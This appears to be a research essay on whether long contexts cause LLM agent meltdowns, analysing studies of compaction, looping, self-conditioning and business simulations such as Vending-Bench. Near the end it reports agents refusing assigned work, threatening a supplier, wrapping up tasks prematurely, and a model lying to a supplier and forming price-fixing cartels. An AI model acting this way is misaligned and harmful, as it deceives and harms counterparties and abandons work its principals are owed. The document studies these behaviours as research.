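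Mittal measured how much the log-odds of success fell each time the number of operations doubled. The slope was −0.44 for the natural version, −0.69 for the compressed one and −0.40 for the padded one. A slope of −0.44 means each doubling multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.44), or about 0.64. If a model succeeded 90% of the time with two operations, then with 32 operations, after four doublings, these slopes would give success rates of about 61% for the natural version, 36% for the compressed one and 64% for the padded one. In the actual results, the natural version had the highest success rate at every number of operations, because the padded version started from a lower level.

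Mittal reasons that if long contexts caused the decline, shortening them should have made it less steep. It became steeper, so Mittal concludes that the cause must be the number of dependent steps. But the compressed version removed information as well as text. If the carried state contained a wrong balance, the model could no longer go back to the earlier operations and work out the right one. The decline may therefore have become steeper because losing this information hurt performance more than shortening the text helped.

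The experiment also never tested long contexts. Mittal gives no token counts, but with at most 32 operations, even 200 tokens per turn would total only 6,400. Du and colleagues used filler to show that some small models already lose accuracy at that length. But if contexts do serious harm only at 50,000 or 100,000 tokens, this experiment could not have detected that harm. A better test would keep 32 operations and add 100,000 tokens of neutral text.

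These results don't rule out a role for the number of steps. Success fell about as fast in the padded version, where all the operations came in one turn, so the back-and-forth of a conversation did not cause the decline. However, more operations also meant more text in every version, so the study does not separate the effect of steps from that of length.

Mittal also reports that per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the risk of error grows during a run. The use of a simulator suggests that the accuracy scores compare each step with the true state. If so, one persistent error would lower all the later scores, and accuracy could drop without self-conditioning or a growing risk of error.

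### When cutting the history helps

Like Mittal, Sinha and colleagues tried a shorter history, but in their experiment it helped. They gave Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it had, the longer it kept the running sum correct. The task needs only the last total from earlier turns, so deleting the older ones removed mistakes and repetitive text without losing needed information. In Mittal's account-balance task, by contrast, an operation from 20 turns ago may hold the only correct record of an account.

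Both results show that cutting history helps when the deleted part contains errors and nothing the agent still needs. They don't separate the effect of length from the effect of errors. Deleting old turns from the running sum shortened the context and removed errors at the same time, and so did Wang and colleagues' deletions.

An agent may also need the record of a mistake, because its actions have lasting effects. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file, notices, and then continues from a history that omits the deletion, the file is still missing but the agent has no reason to look for it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports this problem and notes that the experiments that established self-conditioning had no environment in which a mistake could persist. In the running-sum task, correcting the history fully undid the mistake. The failed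 actions that Wang and colleagues inserted also had no effect on the simulated house. These studies therefore probably make cleaning a history look safer than it is for an agent that can change files or send emails.

### Is collapse certain?

Mittal also claims that agents are certain to fail on long enough tasks. If each step succeeds with probability r, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing H steps is r^H. For any r below 1, this approaches zero as H grows. Mittal calls the resulting collapse a "mathematical certainty", and the chain-following task seems to illustrate it. The table shows success rates for six of the nine models.

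| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |

These rates don't follow the formula well. If Qwen2.5-72B completes eight links 87% of the time, it should complete sixteen about 76% of the time, since 0.87 × 0.87 is 0.76. It completed sixteen only 13% of the time, so the later links must have been harder or an early problem must have made later ones more likely. All the rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 attempts per cell, but chance can't explain a gap this large. Mittal did not try the compressed and padded versions on this task, so the study doesn't test whether steps or length caused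 its steepest decline.

The projections for longer tasks are inconsistent too. Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. For 100 steps, Mittal projects 24%, while the same calculation gives about 3 × 10⁻²⁰%.

One possible explanation is that Mittal calculated success separately for each model and task and then averaged the results. For example, two models with reliabilities of 0.22 and 1 also average 0.61, and their average success over eight steps is about 50%. If Mittal did this, most of the projected 24% at 100 steps would come from model-task combinations that hardly decline. That projection would be reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that collapse is inevitable within a practical number of steps.

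The formula is also very sensitive to small changes in r, the reliability per step, when r is close to 1. Sinha and colleagues point out that success falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln r steps, which is 69 steps when r is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. They also asked models to add up many numbers in a single turn, and found that GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If errors are independent and never corrected, that requires a reliability of about 0.9999 per addition. Mittal's models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, are far older than the agents of late 2026.

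METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need for it (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. By comparison, a person with a lookup tool could follow 16 links in a few minutes.

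The exact horizons are uncertain. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours would be hard to reach if agents broke down after 16 actions.

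METR's definition of a time horizon assumes that success falls as tasks get longer, but its results show that the fall can come much later than Mittal's table suggests. One reason is better reliability per step, and another is that agents can repair their mistakes. A coding agent that breaks something can run the tests, see the failure and fix it, and then r^H no longer applies. Because steps, errors and tokens grow together, we also can't use time horizons to work out which of them causes the remaining failures.

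### Repeated rejection in short conversations

The experiments so far mostly measure accuracy. The most direct evidence on distressed output comes from the experiment in which Soligo and colleagues rejected every answer to impossible puzzles. Even if each of Gemma 27B's answers had been 1,000 tokens long, its eight-turn conversations would have reached only about 8,000 tokens. The judge's frustration scale also covers some meltdown behavior, since its example of the highest score is the phrase "i am going insane" repeated four times.

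Three variations of this experiment help identify the cause. In one, the user replied with neutral messages such as "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answers. In another, the user rejected the answers, but the model's earlier replies were replaced with a note saying they had been omitted. In the third, the model received the whole conversation as a single message. The table shows the results for the impossible puzzles, with frustration scored from 0 to 10.

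| Version | Mean frustration | Answers scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections, earlier replies visible | rises from 1.5 to 5.5 | over 70% by turn 8 |
| Neutral messages | stays near 1.7 | almost none |
| Rejections, earlier replies hidden | rises from 1.7 to 3.4 | about 14% by turn 5 |
| Rejections, all in one message | reaches 5.7 | 77% by turn 8 |

The neutral version is the most informative about length, because the history grew there too and the puzzle was still impossible, but frustration did not rise. So neither more turns nor being stuck on a puzzle was enough to produce distress. The models' answers may have been shorter when nobody rejected them, but a difference of a few thousand tokens is unlikely to explain such a large gap in frustration.

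Hiding the model's earlier replies reduced frustration but did not eliminate it. Rejection therefore has some effect by itself, and the model's own failed and increasingly upset answers seem to amplify it. This looks like self-conditioning on the tone of the text as well as on its mistakes. Hiding the replies also shortened the context, so this comparison alone could not rule out a length effect, but the neutral version makes one unlikely.

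A few rejections can be enough to make Gemma produce distressed and sometimes incoherent text in a short context. Gemini models became very self-critical but mostly stayed coherent. In at least one exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro announced a final refusal after no more than four rejections of an ordinary request, then broke off into a string of "a" and "an". This looks like a decoding fault triggered in a short conversation, but it is a single example chosen from the most extreme responses.

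Soligo and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever they could. Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from the effect of wrong answers in the running sum, so it might also protect a model from the effect of rejection, but we can't tell from this experiment. An agent also usually learns of its failures from error messages, not from a user who writes "Still wrong. Think harder." A failed test gives the agent information it can use, unlike the rejection of an answer to an impossible puzzle. Both differences could make distress less common in agents than in these conversations.

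Once a breakdown had begun, it tended to continue. Soligo and colleagues took some of the most distressed responses, cut each one off 200 tokens before its end, paraphrased what was left and had models write the rest. Even the version of Gemma that they had trained to stay calm scored 5 or more for distress in 38% of its continuations, although it almost never reached that level without such an opening. None of the models tested recovered consistently.

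## Compaction: shorter context, more repetition

In the most detailed experiment on shortening an agent's context, Qwen3-8B looped about twice as often when its harness compacted the history. If long contexts cause loops, it should have looped less, but compaction had also removed much of the agent's record of what it had already done.

### How harnesses shorten a history

Compaction often starts when the context reaches a set number of tokens. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a documentation page from 2026, gives a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. The model then writes a summary that replaces the whole conversation up to that point. The default prompt is to include anything that would help the work continue, such as the current state and the next steps. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a newer page, recommends that the developer's own program control when compaction happens,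 and explains how to keep the last few turns word for word.

Other harnesses use different thresholds. Inspect, a program for testing models from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compacts by default at 90% of the context window. One agent with a million-token window might therefore compact at 150,000 tokens and another at 900,000. OpenAI lets developers set the threshold, but its service returns the compacted history encrypted, so researchers can't check whether it still includes a particular failed command.

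Compaction is only one of several ways to make room, and they differ in how much of the record they leave.

| Method | What leaves the context | What the model sees instead |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Older turns | A summary |
| Truncation | The oldest turns | Nothing |
| Clearing tool results | Old results | The calls, with a placeholder for each result |
| External notes | Nothing, unless the harness also deletes text | Notes that the agent can reread |
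| Fresh start | The whole conversation | A handoff document for a new agent |

Clearing tool results does the least damage to the record of actions. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing starts by default at 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three latest calls with their results and removes older results but leaves the calls visible. The agent can still see that it read a file, but it has to read the file again to see the contents. Anthropic describes the method as a way to drop results that the agent can fetch again. If the agent also has a tool for keeping notes, it gets a warning to save important information before the results are cleared.

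The same documentation treats repetition as a known risk of summaries. The summary prompt in Anthropic's developer kit tells the model to include approaches that failed and information that would prevent duplicate work. Anthropic also advises against using compaction for tasks that need the exact state of many variables. The account balances in Mittal's compressed condition fit that description. Compaction can also cause a repeat directly. If it starts while a tool call is waiting for its result, the kit deletes the call, and the model makes the call again afterward if it still needs the result.

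### Loop rates on CodeGym

Chen and colleagues measured loops on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. Qwen3-8B attempted 300 tasks, with at most 30 turns each. Whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages. It prompted the same model to summarize the rest, including exact values and the actions the agent had taken. A run counted as looping if it contained at least one exact repeat.

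| What the agent had | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Retrieval from stored history | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 |
| Standard summary | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Summary with a ledger of past actions | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.5 |
| Truncated history | 65.3% | 18.0% | 16.1 |

Lowering the threshold for the standard summary to 2,048 tokens raised the loop rate further, to 64.7%. The agent with the longest context had the lowest loop rate.

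However, even the full-history transcripts averaged only about 24,000 tokens, so the experiment can't rule out that a context of 150,000 tokens also causes loops. The 4,096-token threshold also triggers compaction far more often than Anthropic's default does, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for a typical commercial agent.

In compacted runs, where the harness kept cutting the context back, loops rose from 4.1% of the first five steps to 42.8% of steps 16 to 20. In runs with the full history, they rose from 2.3% to 13.9%. Some rise is expected in both cases, because later steps have more earlier calls to match and the longest runs are often stuck. But the rise was much steeper in the compacted runs, so growing context length is a poor explanation for it.

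The increase was also limited to exact repeats, which rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions under compaction. Near-duplicates, such as the same call with slightly different arguments, fell from 46.7% to 34.3%, so some of the increase may be a shift from near-duplicates to exact repeats.

### The effect of a missing record

Chen and colleagues tested whether lost records cause the repeats at 300 points in compacted runs, each just before the agent chose its next action. At each point, they sampled that choice eight times with the latest completed call and its result in the context, and eight times without them. The agent repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it.

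Deleting a record also shortens the context slightly, but another test kept the length constant. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the original record and 43.3% of the time without it. A one-line note of the call and its result worked almost as well as the original record, with a repeat rate of 17.6%, or 16.5% when the note was inside the summary.

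It is odd, then, that whole runs with a ledger of past actions looped so much. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to use a record they have. But the notes in their test always contained the one record that mattered, whereas a small model writing its own ledger may omit that record or get it wrong.

Missing records can't explain every loop. In 25.2% of the compacted runs, the agent repeated a call that was still verbatim in its context. In another 32.1%, the harness had already summarized every call the agent repeated. The full-history agent looped in 29.0% of runs, so nearly all the extra loops involved summarized calls. The compacted agent had far fewer calls in view but repeated visible ones in almost as many runs as the full-history agent, so a shorter context doesn't seem to have made it better at using the records that remained.

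One result does fit attention dilution. At another set of 150 looping points, with the raw history restored, Qwen3-8B repeated a call 4.9% of the time right after making it and 16.5% of the time at the later point where it had looped. The record of the call was still in the context at that later point, but it may have lost influence as more text followed it. However, the researchers chose these points because the agent had looped there, which partly explains the higher rate.

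### Results for other models

Gemini's runs on CodeGym were shorter, so the harness summarized them at 1,400 tokens. Chen and colleagues' main comparison is between all of Gemini's full-history runs and only those runs in which compaction occurred. This overstates the effect, because compaction occurs in longer runs, which loop more anyway. They also report two fairer comparisons, one on all 300 tasks and the other on just the tasks where compaction occurred. The table gives the share of runs with a loop.

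| Model | All tasks, full history | All tasks, compaction on | Selected tasks, full history | Selected tasks, compaction on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 33.1% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 47.1% |

Even the comparison on selected tasks may exaggerate the effect of compaction, because looping lengthens a run and so makes compaction more likely. Using all the tasks avoids this problem, but includes many short runs in which compaction never happened. Across all tasks, the increase was about 13 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash. The 2-point increase for Flash-Lite could easily be chance, since each model ran only once per task and setting.

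Compaction also raised the loop rate of Qwen3-32B, from 26.0% to 38.5%, but it made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B, which looped in 44.0% of runs with the full history and 43.7% with summaries. Perhaps Llama used its records so little that summarizing them had little effect.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues also reduced looping without changing the compaction settings, using a training method they call DeLoop. They collected 8,000 pairs of actions from Qwen3-8B's own compacted runs. Each pair contained a looping action and the first later action that broke the loop, and they trained the model to prefer the action that broke the loop. The loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. In a control on a separate set of tasks, training on random pairs of actions from the same kind of runs gave a loop rate of 69.5%, slightly above the untrained model's 66.1%.

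The trained agent also stopped sooner, with its average run falling from 15.0 steps to 4.7. At points where the untrained agent had looped, the trained agent declared the task finished 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, but the loop rate per step also fell, from 22.3% to 4.1% for steps 6 to 10.

Removing almost all the loops raised the 8B model's success rate only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so most of its looping runs would probably have failed anyway. Larger models gained more. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, close to the 46.7% that the untrained model reached with its full history.

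The training seems to have changed how the model acts when a record is missing. With the record deleted, the trained 8B model repeated a call 15.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% without the training. Blocking repeats did not have this effect. When the harness refused each repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning, the agent still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Looping at a given context length therefore depends heavily on how the model tends to behave, which training can change.

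### Before and after a single compaction

*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) points out that a long run may include several compactions, so you can't tell from the final result which one changed the agent's behavior. It is easier to isolate the effect of one compaction by restoring the agent's environment to its state at that point, then continuing both with and without the summary.

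*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison at 590 compactions. The agent used the model MiniMax-M3 and worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. The researchers ran 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each. Both sides of the comparison had the same task, number of earlier steps and past errors, and differed only in the text given to the model.

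With the summary, the agent's first action failed more often, by about 11 percentage points. Repeated calls rose by only about 3 points at the first action, but the increase was larger at the second and lasted through the fifth. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent first acts on a mistaken understanding of its situation, and then has to look things up again.

Summarizing recent events also weakened their influence on the agent's next call. Min and colleagues measured how far the agent's choice of next call differed from its choice with the full history, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.149 when the harness kept recent events word for word, 0.233 when it summarized them and 0.289 when it left them out. Summarizing the events therefore preserved less than half of the benefit of keeping them word for word.

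Agents with summaries were also less likely to stop when they were done than agents with the full history. At the point where a run had ended, the agent stopped in 66.6% of samples with the full history but only 44.6% with a summary under a 2,000-token limit. With simple truncation, it stopped in 77.2%, even though most of the history had been removed. Carrying on after finishing a task can look like looping, and in this case a longer context would have helped the agent stop.

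Repeating a call after compaction is sometimes sensible, for example when the summary omits a phone number the agent needs. Chen and colleagues' rule still counts this as a loop because the result appears earlier in the run, even though the model can no longer see it. One such lookup is far from a meltdown, but the looping runs in their study averaged 6.5 looping actions, which is harder to justify. Neither study reports how often a lost record led to a loop from which the agent never recovered.

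### When a shorter history helps

Much of the harm depends on how the model writes the summary. Min and colleagues compared pairs of summaries of the same history, one that had led to many failed or repeated actions and one that had led to fewer. They had a model revise the summary prompt using 12 such pairs, then tested the revised prompt on 168 new tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The table shows average success over two attempts per task.

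| Context | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi K2.7 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Truncation | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| Summary, OpenClaw's prompt | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Summary, revised prompt | 77.1% | 84.5% |

For Kimi, changing the prompt raised success by 38 points under the same token limit. Kimi then scored 1.8 points higher than with the full history, a difference small enough to be chance, but the result shows that a short context can be enough for this kind of task. MiniMax, however, scored almost 9 points lower than with the full history, even with the better summaries.

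*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain with a design in which an ordinary program decides the order of steps and calls the model only for individual judgments. Each call receives the details of the current subtask and short summaries of finished ones, so the context doesn't grow with every step. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 86.8% of the time with this design and a limit of 15 steps. The public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model with 100 steps. The shorter context may have contributed to the gain, but so may the program, since code that controls the order of steps won't repeat one by accident.

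In all these cases, it matters what the discarded text contained, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' running sum. Khanal and colleagues found with their scratchpad that extra notes don't always help either.

### Repetition after the window fills

Suppose an agent works until its context reaches 150,000 tokens. The harness compacts the history to 3,000 tokens, and the agent then rereads six files and reruns a command that had already failed. The lost record of those actions is a likelier cause than the full window, even though the repetition appeared to begin when the window filled up, because the model had only a few thousand tokens in context when it repeated itself.

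Attention dilution could still play a part before compaction. The model may summarize 150,000 tokens badly because the relevant ones receive little attention, and the effects would then appear once the context is short. Chen and Min's experiments don't test this, because their summaries covered only a few thousand tokens. The remedy would depend on whether dilution is damaging the summaries. Compacting earlier would give the model less text to summarize, but it would also mean more compactions and more chances to lose a record.

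Readers of accounts in which agents deteriorate "as the window fills" need a log of compactions to tell whether an agent repeated itself in a long context or because its harness had just shortened the context.

### When a model expects to run out of room

A context limit can also change an agent's behavior before the agent reaches it. A model that expects to run out of room may hurry or stop early, even if it could still use the whole context well.

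The best-known reports concern Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported surprising behavior in how the model managed its context window. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, relayed Cognition's account that the model tracked its context length, summarized aggressively near the end and wrote its observations to files. According to another secondhand account, fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, it also took shortcuts and finished tasks too early. Its estimates of its remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low. Cognition's remedy included turning on a test version of a million-token window.

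In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic called this tendency to wrap up work too soon "context anxiety", but gave no evidence of a feeling behind it. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction was not enough, and the developers had to clear the context entirely and start a fresh agent with a handoff document. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do it, so they dropped the fresh starts and ran the whole project in one session with automatic compaction.

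According to Anthropic's documentation, the service tells Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the size of their context window at the start and, after every tool call, how many tokens are left. No other Claude model receives these messages. If this was already true when Anthropic tested Opus 4.5, the lack of a countdown may explain the improvement just as well as any change in the model does. But if Devin's requests to Sonnet 4.5 included the countdown, it is hard to see why the model's estimates were wrong.

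Harnesses can produce similar effects in other models. Before compacting a history, Inspect can warn the model to save important content to its notes. An agent that suddenly starts taking notes when its context window is 90% full may be responding to that warning, and it might do the same if it received the warning at 20,000 tokens.

The reports about Sonnet 4.5 describe rushed work and early stopping, but no loops or incoherent text. They give no counts and don't compare runs with the same context and different stated limits. They are reasonable evidence that expecting a context limit made one model, which Anthropic has since deprecated, abandon tasks early. This is less likely to explain why the search agents that Xia and colleagues studied gave up, since GLM-4.7 often did so with most of its window still empty.

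## When meltdowns happen in long runs

The fourth premise of the length explanation is that meltdowns begin when the context is long. Checking this requires records of when the trouble started in real runs and how much text the model was receiving then. The most detailed records come from a simulated vending machine business, from the Gemini agent that played *Pokémon Blue*, and from agents that have run in public for months. In most of these cases, the trouble followed a failure or a false belief about the task, but none of the accounts gives the exact context length when the trouble began.

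### Breakdowns after a misread delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It looked for suppliers with a search engine, ordered goods by email, and sent a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs.

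At each step, the harness gave the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Older text dropped out, though the agent could save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Most runs used around 25 million tokens in total across all calls.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who played once for five hours. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that went wrong.

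Backlund and Petersson found that these failures usually began the same way. A supplier's confirmation email gives an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes the goods have arrived and tells the second agent to stock the machine. The goods don't arrive until later that day, so the second agent reports errors. A person would wait or check again in the evening, but the models tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

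In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent also wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the business. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. At message 391 it refused to continue because "the business is dead". The harness kept sending reminders to carry on, and the agent kept refusing until the run ended at message 1,076.

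Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day. It first threatened legal action with 30 days' notice, but by message 1,460 it was giving one second's notice.

o3-mini, an OpenAI model, made the same mistake about a delivery and later stopped calling tools correctly. It wrote that it was advancing to the next day but never made the call that would do so, and this went on for about 1,300 messages. Such failures don't require a long context. Mittal found replies that the harness couldn't read as a valid action in 21% of runs, most of which were probably only a few thousand tokens long. They became more common as the number of steps grew.

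These traces show what set off the trouble but not why the agents failed to recover. A long context might make a model more likely to misread an email, or less likely to reconsider its reading afterward. Backlund and Petersson chose the traces as illustrations and don't report how many runs began with a delivery error.

One run that did recover gives better evidence about the effect of context length. At message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed. More than 700 messages later, it was writing pleas for something to do and asking whether it was "doomed to endlessly repeat the same tasks". At message 1,081, it identified that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, and it then restocked the machine and made some sales. Its conclusion about the delivery had changed, but its context was no shorter than when it broke down, because under a rolling cap the history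 grows to 30,000 tokens and then stays there.

An agent could also get stuck without any obvious failure. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, its sales didn't rise, and it seemed to fall into loops of waiting for the next day, perhaps because nothing forced it to act anymore. The cap on its history was the same as before.

### Days until the memory filled

Backlund and Petersson tested whether long inputs caused the decline by comparing the day each model's sales stopped with the day its history reached the cap. The table shows the averages for each model and how much of the run had passed when sales stopped.

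| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) | Difference | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 | 82% |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 | 42% |
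| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 | 13% |

They argue that if length were the cause, sales should stop while the context is still growing, but some models' sales stopped long after that. The correlation between the date sales stopped and the date the context stopped growing is only 0.167. They conclude that growing input length can't be the sole explanation. The paper's abstract goes further and suggests that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits".

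The low correlation of 0.167 depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to about 0.81 without it. That model's figures may be unreliable because they probably come from one run instead of five. Its average and worst results are identical, at $273.70 and 118 units sold, and the human player, who had a single run, also has matching average and worst results. The rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about 0.57 with all nine models. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.167 runs from about −0.56 to 0.75.

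But the higher figure is not good evidence that length causes breakdowns, because the day an agent's memory fills and the day it breaks down both depend on how quickly it uses tokens. Suppose every agent breaks down once its total history reaches 45,000 tokens, because by then it has made 30 mistakes. An agent that adds 600 tokens per simulated day fills its 30,000-token memory on day 50 and breaks down on day 75. One that adds 3,000 tokens a day fills its memory on day 10 and breaks down on day 15. The two dates are perfectly correlated, even though the mistakes caused every breakdown.

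The day sales stopped is also a poor measure of when a meltdown began. The human player's sales "stopped" on day 67, after 100% of the run, because the session ended. A successful agent's sales also "stop" when its run ends. Sonnet kept to the same strategy throughout its best run, so some of its 102 days reflect the limit of 2,000 messages rather than a breakdown. Haiku sold an average of only 23 units per run, so its 8 days mostly mean that it barely got started, and its threats to the supplier peaked months later.

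Averages don't show this variation. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one successful run and four that failed within a few days without selling anything, so its average of 15 days may not be close to the result of any single run.

On the day the memory filled, the context stopped growing and the harness began deleting the oldest messages. Sales for three Gemini models stopped within a week. Either a limit on how much text those models could handle or the loss of old orders and supplier details could explain this equally well.

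The longest gap in the table, Sonnet's 51 days, is the strongest part of the argument against length. It shows that reaching 30,000 tokens doesn't make the model break down at once, but a full context could still raise the risk of a breakdown each day. If that risk were 2% a day, the average wait would be 50 days.

Backlund and Petersson doubt that context length caused the meltdowns, because the cap was low compared with the 100,000 to 2 million tokens that the models accepted. That is a fair point about their own runs, but the cap also means that the runs contain no evidence about an agent working with 150,000 tokens of history.

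### Memory of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens

The best evidence for a length effect comes from another part of the same study. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with memory capped at 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory earned less. They set the length themselves and kept the model and the business the same, so differences between models can't explain the result.

This is surprising because agents often repeat themselves after their context is compacted. An agent with a 10,000-token context loses its record of orders and emails much sooner than one with 60,000 tokens. Agents with less context could have compensated by taking more notes, but the three groups used their note-taking tools about equally.

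However, a larger memory also keeps failures in the context for longer. Suppose an agent fails to restock its machine and then writes 12,000 tokens of alarmed emails about it. A 10,000-token cap would have removed the original error from the context by then, while a 60,000-token cap would keep both the error and all the emails. Wang and colleagues found that deleting recent failures helped their household agents, and a small cap does something similar automatically. So context length and accumulated failures could each explain the result about equally well.

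The comparison also had only five runs for each cap. With a 30,000-token cap, two of GPT-4o mini's runs made money and the other three failed early with few sales, so one more success or failure would have changed the average considerably. The score was based on money, not the number of meltdowns. Performance declined even with a 10,000-token cap.

### Newer business simulations

The second version of the test adds many of the problems that caused trouble for the first agents. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each run covers a simulated year, and the score is the average final bank balance across five runs. According to a third-party brief, also titled *Vending-Bench* (2026), the harness trims the history to about 69,000 tokens, more than twice the original cap, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

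Newer models still make money. According to the brief, Gemini 3 Pro led in late November 2025 with $5,478, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with $4,967, each starting with $500. These agents had more text in context and probably met more failed deliveries than the agents of early 2025, so neither 30,000 tokens nor a late delivery is enough to make a current model collapse. But each score is an average of five runs, which can include one that went badly wrong, and the scores don't show when in the run that happened.

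The problems reported for the strongest models have changed too, and now include dishonesty that requires an agent to stay coherent. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, which makes the test, describes how Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

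Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not at the maximum setting. More computation per decision therefore didn't always help, though the lower balance at the maximum setting could be due to worse decisions as easily as to a meltdown.

A poor balance at the end of a long run doesn't show that the run's length caused it. *CEO-Bench* (2026), which has agents run a simulated company, cut its usual period from 500 days to 50 and told the models about the shorter deadline. None of them finished with more cash than they started with, so they were making poor decisions well before a long history could build up.

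*AhaBench* (2026) includes a vending business in which each decision is a fresh request containing the instructions, the current state of the business and at most eight short summaries of recent events. The benchmark compares earnings in the first 90 days with those in the last 90. A decline between the two periods could come from the agent's earlier mistakes or a harder market, but not from a growing context.

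*AgentLongBench* (2026) also found that length is only part of the problem. Accuracy fell sharply as episodes grew longer, but models also did worse when the answer was buried in dense tool results, even when the total amount of text was the same. They struggled most when they had to track a changing state over many steps, which running a vending machine also requires.

### Repetition and panic in *Pokémon*

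Besides length, "context poisoning" may also explain why the Pokémon agent repeated itself in contexts well past 100,000 tokens. The appendix to *Gemini 2.5* uses this term for false statements about the game that get into the agent's goals and summaries and take a long time to remove. The agent then pursues impossible or irrelevant goals, which the appendix calls "highly related" to the looping.

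In one case, the agent thought it might make a guard move by entering and leaving a house. In another, it spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard. The tea exists only in later remakes of the game, so the false belief came from the model's training, not from a long context. Before the second full run, the developer told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to have prevented several such mistakes.

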